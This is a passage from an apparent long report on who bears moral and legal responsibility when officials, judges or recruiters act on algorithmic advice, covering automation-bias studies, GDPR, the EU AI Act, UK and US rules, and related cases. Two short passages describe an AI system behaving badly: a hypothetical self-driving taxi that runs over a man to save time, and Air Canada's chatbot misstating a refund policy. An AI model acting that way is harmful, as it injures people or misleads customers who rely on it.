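One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, because they thought there was too much water in the system when there was too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that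 the operators made it worse, but argues that this account left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Her other main example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed. Likewise, if the city's contract describes the software as a tool that only makes recommendations, every wrong refusal is by definition the official's mistake.

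The public does not always blame the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, and the public blamed the computer and its manufacturer. The technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, the software had plainly not worked as intended, and investigators had spent months on the case before the press reported it. The official has none of these protections. The software handled the record it had as designed, and the evidence of the mistake was in her file, so people are likely to blame her heavily, whether or not she deserves it.

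Elish's concept treats blame as misplaced, which implies that it belongs somewhere else, but she gives no general account of where. She studies how the public and the press perceive fault. The concept is also open to abuse as an excuse, because almost any official could say that a badly built system was responsible.

A reasonable reply is to treat the crumple zone as a partial excuse and ask what other conscientious officials would have done with the same screen, training and workload. This official has little excuse if most of them would have opened the payslips, but if 19 out of 20 would have approved the refusal, singling her out mainly protects the system. Finding the system's builders at fault does not automatically reduce her own fault, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided up.

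### The people who built and bought the system

Like the bank's risk team, the people who set up the city's system had more influence over the refusal than the official did. A programmer matched tax records by name alone, although checking dates of birth as well would have distinguished the two men. A manager bought the software without testing how it matched people. Someone chose the cut-off, and someone else decided how many cases an official should get through in a day. They had weeks or months to think about these choices, while the official had minutes to think about hers.

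For decades, public administration has been shifting discretion from "street-level" bureaucrats, who deal with citizens, to "system-level" bureaucrats, who turn policy into software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing describes this shift in decisions about loans, benefits and fines. It seems fair that much of the responsibility should move with that discretion. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, responsibility would fall on many of the same people.

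Computer ethicist Don Gotterbarn describes a programmer who wrote code to move an X-ray device up and down a pole to whatever height a technician set. The code did this correctly, but the programmer never considered that someone might be underneath. A technician later lowered the device to table height while a patient was still there, and it crushed the patient to death. Gotterbarn argues that programmers have a moral duty to think about how people will use their work, even where the law does not require it. Kirsten Martin similarly argues that a firm that sells software for a particular kind of decision takes on an obligation to understand what matters in that decision, because it knows how it designed the product.

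The usual objection is the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a result when many people each contributed a little. The programmer, the manager and the supplier had never heard of this tenant. The programmer may reply that the specification mentioned only names. The manager may say that the supplier promised accurate results, and the supplier may say that the city is responsible for its own data, much as Palantir said about Maven.

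They did not need to have heard of him. Philosophers disagree about how precisely people must foresee a harm to be blameworthy for it, but on one common view they need only foresee that someone might suffer roughly this kind of harm. Anyone who works with population records should expect some people to share a name. The objection would be stronger if the error had come from a rare interaction between two programs that each worked well alone.

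Helen Nissenbaum, who studies the ethics of information technology, also questions the assumption that a single person must be responsible. She argues that accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome, though it is tempting to excuse the rest once someone has paid compensation. On this view, the tenant can demand an answer from the programmer, the manager and the official, and none of them can refuse simply because the others also played a part.

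### When nobody seems to qualify

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines that keep learning while in use would create responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible, though nobody meets the conditions. Matthias reasoned that if neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do, neither can fairly be held responsible for it, and if the machine isn't responsible either, nobody is.

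The argument needs some changes when the machine only advises, because a person still decides each case. For no one to be responsible, everyone involved would need a good excuse. The official would have to lack the time or information to spot the error, the manager would have to have tested the software properly, and the developers would have to have been unable to predict what it would learn. The tenant's case falls well short of this, since matching people by name alone is an ordinary blunder. A gap in responsibility would be more plausible if the software had learned an obscure pattern that passed every test and then failed for one unusual applicant.

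Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates such gaps. He argues, as Bleher and Braun (2022) summarise in *Diffused responsibility*, that people routinely hold pet owners responsible for damage their animals do, even when the owners had no direct control and could not have foreseen it. But the owner of a gentle, well-trained dog that suddenly bites someone may owe the victim help and an explanation without deserving blame. The city could likewise owe the tenant an apology, an explanation and a flat even if none of its staff had done anything wrong. Tigard's example shows that someone can always answer for a harm, which matters a great deal to the tenant, but it doesn't show that someone always deserves blame, since some harms may be accidents.

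Bleher and Braun think the more common problem is that there are too many candidates for responsibility. Their main example is a "digital tumour board", software that recommends breast cancer treatments using doctors' past decisions. If it contributes to a bad decision, people could hold the developers, the supplier, the hospital or the doctors responsible. They call this a diffusion of responsibility and think responsibility gaps result from managing it badly. A familiar version is the bystander effect, in which nobody feels responsible enough to help. As with Maven, the programmer and the official may each have assumed that the other was checking the record.

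Influence that nobody planned can also lead to a gap. Crompton (2021), in *The decision-point-dilemma*, notes that researchers have concentrated on how AI is meant to influence its users and have paid much less attention to unintended influence. The city meant the score to inform the official. Perhaps nobody meant the large red number at the top of the screen to make her stop reading, and she may not have noticed that it did. According to Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, Crompton also points out that decision support can make it hard to identify a purely human "decision-point", and questions whether it is right to blame users whose psychological biases lead them to rely on AI too much.

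This helps the official more than it helps the city. Unless someone had warned her about the influence, she can hardly be blamed for failing to resist it. But an unintended effect can still be foreseeable. Skitka and her colleagues published their experiment on automation bias in 1999, so anyone who buys such a system today should expect officials to miss some of its mistakes, and can test how many.

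### Decisions that do not express anyone's values

Zeiser argues that advice can create a different kind of gap even when there is somebody to blame. He separates three questions that people often confuse. *Accountability* is about who deserves blame or punishment, *answerability* is about who can explain and justify the decision, and *attributability* is about whose decision it was, meaning whose values it expresses. For example, a lenient judge's sentences express leniency. The answers can differ, as when a manager takes the blame for an employee's decision.

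Zeiser gives the example of Susan, a recruiter who values diversity, specialist skills and a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. When she reads every application herself, her choice reflects those values. If she follows software that ranks candidates by weights she does not understand, she still makes the choice, but it reflects her values less. Zeiser's "attributability gap" arises when the values built into a tool significantly affect the outcome and the person using it has not endorsed them. Even if the tool's values happen to match Susan's, the gap remains unless she knows what they are.

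The tenant's case shows how much can depend on such a value. Like the bank's cut-off for loans, the city's cut-off reflects a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. A cut-off of 75 percent implies that refusing an honest tenant is three times as bad as paying a dishonest one. Suppose the official thinks it is nine times as bad, because honest tenants may lose their homes. Her own cut-off would be 90 percent, and she would have paid this tenant even with the wrong score of 82. By following the city's cut-off, she applied a judgement that she had not made, did not know about and would have rejected.

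Zeiser considers three remedies. The supplier could make the tool's values clear enough for users to endorse or reject, though current methods for explaining AI give only limited help. For example, a heat map can show which part of a medical scan influenced a model, but the doctor still has to work out whether that was a good reason. The supplier could also let users adjust the values, or have the software provide only information and leave the weighing to them. The last option would help the official, who could apply her own cut-off to the score. But somebody would still have made value judgements about how closely two records must match before the software treats them as one person's, and how much effort to spend on avoiding mistakes.

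One could object that a public official is not supposed to express her own values. If one official used a cut-off of 75 percent and her neighbour used 90, two tenants with identical claims would get different results depending on who opened the file. This is a strong objection to making the official responsible for every value judgement, but somebody still has to be responsible for each one. If the city council debated the cut-off and chose 75 percent knowing what it implied, the refusal expressed the council's values, and tenants could vote against its members. If 75 was the supplier's default and nobody at the city thought about it, the refusal expressed no one's considered view of how many honest people the city should turn away. Zeiser allows for this kind of answer, since he says the seriousness of a gap depends on how much individual judgement matters to the decision.

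Under his argument, the official can still be to blame for neglecting the payslips, even though the values behind the refusal were not hers.

### The technology's share

Some philosophers argue that the software played an active part in what the official did. Bruno Latour argued that artefacts help to shape what people do, and Peter-Paul Verbeek calls them "active mediators" of human perception and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an alcohol lock, which prevents a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Verbeek finds three kinds of agency in any such action, belonging to the person who acts, the designer and the artefact. In the tenant's case, the screen presented him to the official as a probable fraudster before she had read anything he had written, which affected what kind of decision she thought she was making.

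The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson warns that treating computers as moral agents in their own right draws attention away from the people who make and use them. Verbeek mostly avoids this problem, since he does not think artefacts have moral agency on their own. People also use technology in ways its designers did not expect. Another official might have treated a score of 82 as a reason to phone the tenant. Mediation is therefore a good explanation of how the score influenced the official, and a reason to examine the screen as well as the people, but it does not establish how much anyone is to blame.

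Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) go further and argue, in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, that an AI system can itself be blameworthy. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal and the same information, does the same thing. Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations. They argue that this indifference is a lack of certain desires, such as the desire to do what is right, and that Tesber lacks them too.

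Critics object that computers cannot be punished because they cannot suffer, or that they do not understand what they are doing. The punishment objection does not apply to Altehenger and colleagues, who are concerned only with attributability. They think it is appropriate to judge the taxi's conduct as ruthless and disapprove of it, which can serve as a protest or start a conversation about what is acceptable. This kind of blame does not require punishing the taxi, resenting it or getting an explanation from it. The objection about understanding is harder to dismiss, because it is unclear whether something can be indifferent to morality without being able to understand it.

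The claim covers only some AI systems, and the city's software is probably not one of them. Tesber monitors its surroundings and chooses among actions to reach a goal. The scoring software turns records into a number and has no goal that the tenant's home could obstruct. Even if the software were blameworthy, disapproving of it would not give the tenant an explanation or his flat.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders offer a more practical version of the idea. They suggest treating some artificial agents as accountable but not responsible, much as people correct a dog without thinking it morally responsible. People would correct software by modifying or deleting it. The city should fix its record matching, but it can do that without calling the software accountable.

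### Bad advice from a colleague

Suppose instead that the advice came from a colleague in the city's fraud department, who confused the two men and wrote, "Probably fraudulent, refuse." Much would stay the same. The official could still have read the payslips, and her excuse would still depend on her workload and how reliable this colleague had been. The colleague might be prejudiced too. The Blog of the APA (2023) points out that a human financial adviser may be less likely to lend to people of colour, and that computer systems often reproduce such biases because they learn from biased human decisions.

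People can also defer too much to other people. The crews of two American warships near *Vincennes* correctly identified the airliner as civilian but did not dispute the *Vincennes* crew's mistaken identification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two ships' captains assumed that the Aegis system was giving the *Vincennes* crew information that their own ships did not have.

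The comparison fails first because software cannot take responsibility as a colleague can. The colleague looked at this tenant's file, had a duty to get it right and can apologise for the mistake. If the official was entitled to trust the colleague, much of the blame passes to someone who dealt with the case. If the official trusted software instead, any blame she escapes can pass only to people who never saw the tenant's application, and perhaps to nobody. The official can also ask her colleague, "Are you sure it's the same man?", and the question may be enough to reveal the error. Software may list its sources or even answer in fluent sentences, but it does not stake its own reputation or conscience on the answer.

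Zeiser accepts that people constantly rely on the value judgements of others, such as scientists and witnesses. He suggests that machine learning also differs because its developers make such judgements at many stages, often by intuition and without a formal method. This difference seems less decisive, because the colleague in the fraud department probably relies on intuition too. It matters more that the official knows who her colleague is and can learn how careful she tends to be.

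In another respect, bad advice from a machine is harder to excuse. A tired colleague may mix up two men once, but software that matches people by name will mix up applicants every time two of them share a name. The city can discover this by running the software on thousands of old cases before using it on a real tenant, which it cannot do with a colleague. The official may have more of an excuse for trusting software that her employer has approved, but the managers who approved it have less excuse.

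### How people assign and feel responsibility

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people feel less responsible when a machine narrows their choices. In the experiment, 274 participants watched ten videos of delivery flights by an autonomous drone. Each flight ran into trouble, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. The screen always listed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out any it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the last flight, every action led to a crash.

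Participants with one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. These feelings did not differ significantly between participants with two, four or six options. Restricting people to one option also made the flights safer, because they made better decisions than the rest, but reducing the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

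Part of this difference may have been justified. The groups with more options made more mistakes in the first nine flights, so they had more crashes to feel responsible for. But nobody could have saved the drone in the last flight, so people with six options had no more control than people with one. If that crash affected their ratings, they were probably responding to the appearance of a choice. The official was in a similar position to the one-option group, since her screen offered a single recommendation to accept or reject. Participants rejected every option in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, but rejecting could not save the drone, whereas the official could have saved the tenant's flat by rejecting the recommendation.

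The results for other parties are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between groups. The paper's results show no significant change for the developer, but participants rated the AI differently when they had one option than when they had six. Faas and colleagues also found that participants held the AI about as responsible as its developers, which conflicts with most philosophical accounts of who can be responsible.

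Outside observers also shift responsibility from the person to the machine. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how responsible the human reviewer and the AI each were for a fictional legal decision that had gone wrong.

| What the AI did | Human reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
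|---|---|---|
| Searched for and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation the reviewer could inspect and reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis; the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The official's formal position is closest to the middle row, but with one minute per case she would be nearer the bottom one. The AI's responsibility rating rose by 2.77 points from the first version to the last, while the reviewer's fell by only 1.69, so participants do not seem to have been dividing a fixed amount of responsibility between the two. The questionnaire also averaged answers about legal responsibility, blame, the duty to prevent errors and responsibility for confirming the recommendation. Someone could reasonably think the reviewer had a full duty to prevent the error but deserved little blame for missing it, and an average would not show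 that.

Feeling responsible may not make people act responsibly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people generally accepted responsibility while using the system. But their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong, and those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to do so.

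These findings cannot settle whether the official is to blame. A city could make her feel more responsible by adding a second useless button to her screen, without giving her any more control over the outcome. It could make her feel less responsible by telling her that the software decides, even if she had plenty of time to read the payslips. Observers can make similar mistakes, as they probably did when they blamed the Three Mile Island operators before anyone had explained the control room to them.

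The findings are still relevant to the philosophical argument, because philosophers often test their theories against judgements about cases. Sher's view, for instance, relies on the judgement that the mother who forgot her dog is blameworthy. Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people blame her only because the bad outcome leads them to assume that she did not care. Murray and colleagues reported evidence against this in 2019. They found that people's judgements of responsibility for forgetting depended mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much the person seemed to care. If the same is true of decisions with machine advice, people's judgement of the official should depend more on how much time she had for each file than on how sorry she is.

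## What the law counts as a human decision

The official in the tenant's case approved the refusal her screen recommended without opening the payslips. The tenant may have a right to an explanation or to a new review by a person if the law treats the refusal as the software's decision, but rules on automated decisions may give him nothing if the law treats it as hers. Many rules apply only when a machine's part in a decision passes a threshold, and lawmakers have set very different thresholds.

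### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, "solely" would seem to exclude any decision for which an employee clicked "approve".

The EU's top court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected a narrow reading of "automated decision" in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the removal of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added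 that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision.

Article 22 has three conditions, and the CJEU found the score met all of them. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA's calculation did. Third, the decision must significantly affect the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that lenders drew "strongly" on the score and a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

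The crucial step was choosing which act to call the decision. If it is the bank's refusal, a loan officer's involvement may take it outside Article 22. But no person took part in producing the score, so if the score is the decision, the officer's actions matter only as evidence of the score's effect.

The court refused to treat the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision because the applicant would then have had a right to an explanation that nobody could provide. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind the score, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might have had to, but it generally would not have had the information. In a 2025 case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied in a form the person can understand, so a bare formula is not enough.

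If a score counts as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When the exception is contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the result.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a German forum for legal scholars, points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The court gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether the ruling would apply if lenders refused only 70 percent of applicants with poor scores. A credit agency's duties also depend on how lenders use its scores, which it may not know. The loophole arises because three parties are involved, so the argument based on it is weaker when a bank calculates its own scores and already has the information.

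The court also relied on how often the result followed the score. This is a serious weakness in a test of who decided, because the result could follow the score just as often whether the score controlled the decision in practice or an officer considered it carefully and agreed. The weakness matters less for the right to an explanation, since the applicant needs to know how the score was produced even if a diligent officer agreed with it.

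### What the software is for

How the EU's AI Act applies depends much less on what the person does. The Act lists high-risk uses, including screening job applicants and scoring people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how narrow this exemption is meant to be.

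A system qualifies for the exemption only if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but not if it labels some of them "less useful". A tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions can also qualify, but not if it recommends what to do with a particular claim. Any system that profiles people, which means evaluating things like their reliability, health or performance at work, is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

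The exemption favours software that is used after a person has decided. A program that points out a contradiction in a finished assessment can qualify, while one that shows a score before the person decides usually can't. This fits the evidence that people tend to make up their minds early and that the first number they see affects their later judgments.

A provider, the company that develops or sells the system, cannot avoid the classification by adding a person, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is set before any recruiter or loan officer uses it. Splitting the work among several modules does not help either, because the European Commission would assess them together if their joint output influences an individual decision. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify for an exemption, but they must document their reasoning. The amendments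 that the EU adopted in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, reduced the paperwork but kept the duty to register exempted systems in a public database.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Human oversight is therefore one of the duties that follow once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, whereas a person's involvement can take a decision outside the GDPR's rule. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to give overseers training, authority and support. But it sets no minimum time per case, and it does not expressly protect an overseer whose employer penalises disagreement. A bank could therefore satisfy much of the wording while giving overseers too little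 time and penalising them for disagreeing.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks seem wise, but two people comparing the same two photographs are still likely to be fooled by the same resemblance.

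### What the person does

Britain inherited the GDPR's Article 22 and replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. An organisation can therefore no longer easily avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee click without reading. The act does not define "meaningful", though it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

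Crossing this threshold has milder consequences than in the EU. British organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

The same section of the act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services than the ordinary British test, which requires something closer to real participation. The services' decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An analyst who could open a file but never does would satisfy this test, because it requires only the authority to intervene.

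*Recruitment rewired*, a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British privacy regulator, concludes that many employers with automated recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, many had described their tools as decision support, but the regulator often found no meaningful human involvement in practice.

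California's rules are more precise about what a reviewer has to do. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. The definition of involvement, quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, is demanding, so the rules cover more than that wording might suggest. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A bank officer who has that authority but only twelve seconds to review a decision would probably fail the second requirement. The definition doesn't address the consequences a reviewer might face for disagreeing with the output.

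The California Privacy Protection Agency had first proposed a lower threshold. Its *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom urged the agency to avoid stifling the industry, and that the final rules reflected such concerns. Some commenters still thought the narrower definition was too broad, while others feared that companies would find a loophole. The agency rejected both complaints.

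### Colorado's two tests

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. The law covered AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. An output could be a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome.

The replacement, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, covers technology that "materially influences" such decisions. The law firm ZwillGen says the output must be more than a trivial factor and must actually affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. This is somewhat narrower than the old test. Suppose an employer rates applicants out of 100, software supplies 5 of those points, and an applicant falls 20 points short of the cutoff. The software's score did not change this result, but it arguably met the old test because it could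 have changed a closer one.

"Actually affects" is also hard to prove, because an applicant would have to show what the recruiter would have done without the software. The statute's list of examples may help, since a ranking that determines which applications a recruiter reads plainly affects who gets an interview. The state's attorney general must issue rules by 1 January 2027 on what the phrase means, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

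### Risk scores in sentencing

Wisconsin's highest court had to draw a similar line for judges. Eric Loomis, charged over a drive-by shooting, pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret.

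In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use such scores. Judges may consider a score, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely remain in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Pre-sentence reports with COMPAS scores must include written warnings, one of which is that some studies had raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

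The distinction between considering a score and letting it determine the result is sensible but very hard to enforce. A judge can nearly always find other reasons, such as a criminal record or the seriousness of the offence, and sincerely believe that they were enough. The judge in this case said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may have been right, but such assurances prove little, as the pilots who "remembered" signs of a fire that had never been there show. The warnings may not help much either, since researchers have found mixed results when testing warnings on other tasks.

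### Weapons that select and systems that recommend

The EU's AI Act excludes military systems. In the United States, the best-known rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's main threshold is whether a weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If it can, it is autonomous, and senior officials must generally approve it before development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, a description that fits Patriot's automatic mode fairly well. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected,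 though its software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them by priority.

Maven recommends targets on a screen and does not launch anything. The directive concerns weapon systems, so on the most natural reading it does not cover a separate planning platform. The Pentagon's definition of a weapon system includes the related equipment a weapon needs, but a Tomahawk does not need Maven, because it can fly to coordinates from any source, including a paper list. This weakens the argument that Maven and the missile form a single weapon system.

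Even if the directive did cover Maven, it would probably treat the combination as semi-autonomous as long as a person chose each target. Its definitions do not specify how long that person must look or what else they must check, so a commander who approves a recommended target in ten seconds has selected it just as much as one who spends an hour with fresh imagery. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" might require more in some circumstances, but it is too general to serve as a threshold. The law of war and the military's targeting doctrine still apply to recommended targets, though the doctrine leaves target vetting optional.

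### What is in force in December 2026

Several of these rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late. The European Commission gives the new dates in its draft guidelines.

| Rule | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing, which can include a score | In force since 2018 |
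| EU AI Act, Articles 6(3) and 14 | Use on the high-risk list, unless the system has no material influence | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027; to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No meaningful human involvement | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | In effect since 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part |
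| Colorado, 2024 law | Substantial factor | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Material influence | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| *State v. Loomis* | Score may not determine the sentence | Wisconsin precedent since 2016 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention | Rewritten in January 2023 |

California's compliance date comes from Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. Colorado's could still be delayed. The company xAI sued over the original law, the federal government joined the suit, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* warned in May 2026 that the challenge might delay the new law. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025 but kept the word "solely".

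### One hiring tool under four rules

Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores and ranks 200 applicants for a job. The recruiter may interview anyone, but for 48 of the last 50 vacancies she has invited the tool's top five. The applicant ranked 60th is rejected. Under two of the four rules below, whether that rejection counts as a human decision depends on how the recruiter works, so the table compares two cases. In the first, she reads all 200 applications and nearly always agrees with the ranking. In the second, she opens only the top five.

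| Rule | She reads all 200 | She opens only the top five | What the applicant in 60th place can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably applies | Applies | A prohibition with exceptions, now |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | Oversight and other duties, from December 2027 |
| UK act | Probably does not apply | Probably applies | Information, a human review and a chance to contest, now |
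| California rules | Do not apply if she understands the scores and weighs the rest of the file | Apply | Rights to access information and, with exceptions, to opt out, from January 2027 |

The answer is simplest under the AI Act. The Commission's draft guidelines describe almost this exact tool, including recruiters who can override it, and classify it as high-risk, however diligent the recruiter is.

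Under the GDPR, the 195 people whose applications she never opens have a strong case even without the SCHUFA ruling, because no person took part in rejecting them. If she reads every application, the rejected applicants have to argue that the score is itself the decision, since a low rank almost always leads to rejection. This argument seems likely to succeed against a supplier that calculates the scores and keeps its method secret, as SCHUFA did. If the employer runs the tool alone and can explain it, the outcome is harder to predict.

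The British and Californian rules depend on what the recruiter did with the particular application. She can be fully involved in choosing between the applicants ranked fourth and fifth and not involved at all in rejecting the one ranked 60th. Her long interviews with the finalists would not show that she was involved in that rejection. If there are 200 applications, reading each for three minutes would take ten hours. If she has one hour, she can spend 18 seconds on each, and it would be hard to call that meaningful involvement or an analysis of the relevant information.

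### A low threshold or a high one

The best argument for a low threshold is that machines affect people's lives well before they replace human decision-makers. In Wilson, Sim and colleagues' hiring experiment, participants read the résumés and could refuse the AI's biased advice but mostly followed it, so a rule that covers only decisions made without human involvement might not have applied to the bias at all. A high threshold also gives employers a reason to add a token reviewer. The ICO's findings suggest that many employers wrongly believe their decisions count as human, and rejected applicants rarely have enough information to prove them wrong.

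On the other hand, nearly every modern decision involves some software, so a rule that covers anything that assists a decision may cover a search box that happens to put one application above another. Small employers would face costs with little benefit to applicants, and regulators would have to supervise more systems than they could examine. In its July amendments, the EU conceded that the AI Act had already created a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers expected.

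Incentives are another argument for a rule like California's, which lets an employer avoid the duties by giving a trained reviewer real authority and enough time. If the same duties apply either way, as in the AI Act's classification, the employer avoids no duties by paying for ten hours of careful reading. The strength of this argument depends on the quality of the review, and Douer and Meyer's experiments show that human involvement does not automatically produce better decisions.

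The right threshold probably depends on what the law requires once a decision crosses it. California kept fairly substantial duties but narrowed the range of tools they cover. Colorado kept a broad trigger but dropped the impact assessments and risk-management programmes that its first law had required (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). Colorado's approach makes sense when the duties are light. Telling an applicant that software ranked them adds a sentence to a rejection email, so it is reasonable to require this whenever the ranking played a real part. A law that bans the ranking, or requires someone to spend ten hours on every vacancy, needs stronger evidence that the software is settling the result and that a person would do better.

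## Who is liable when the machine only advised

The tenant in the invented housing case might win a review of the refusal, but he has already lost his flat. To get compensation, he would usually have to show that somebody breached a duty to him and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates. The programmer who matched records by name may have affected the outcome more than anyone, yet owe the tenant nothing if the law gives him no claim against a programmer he never dealt with. Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay in full for an employee's carelessness even if the employer did nothing wrong. The tenant would therefore normally sue the city rather than the official, subject to the special protections that many countries give public bodies.

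### The organisation that uses the machine

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

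In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

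Moffatt decided to buy, and the machine only advised. This did not help Air Canada, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires the claimant to have relied on what the defendant told them. The person's decision to act on the advice is therefore part of what the claimant must prove.

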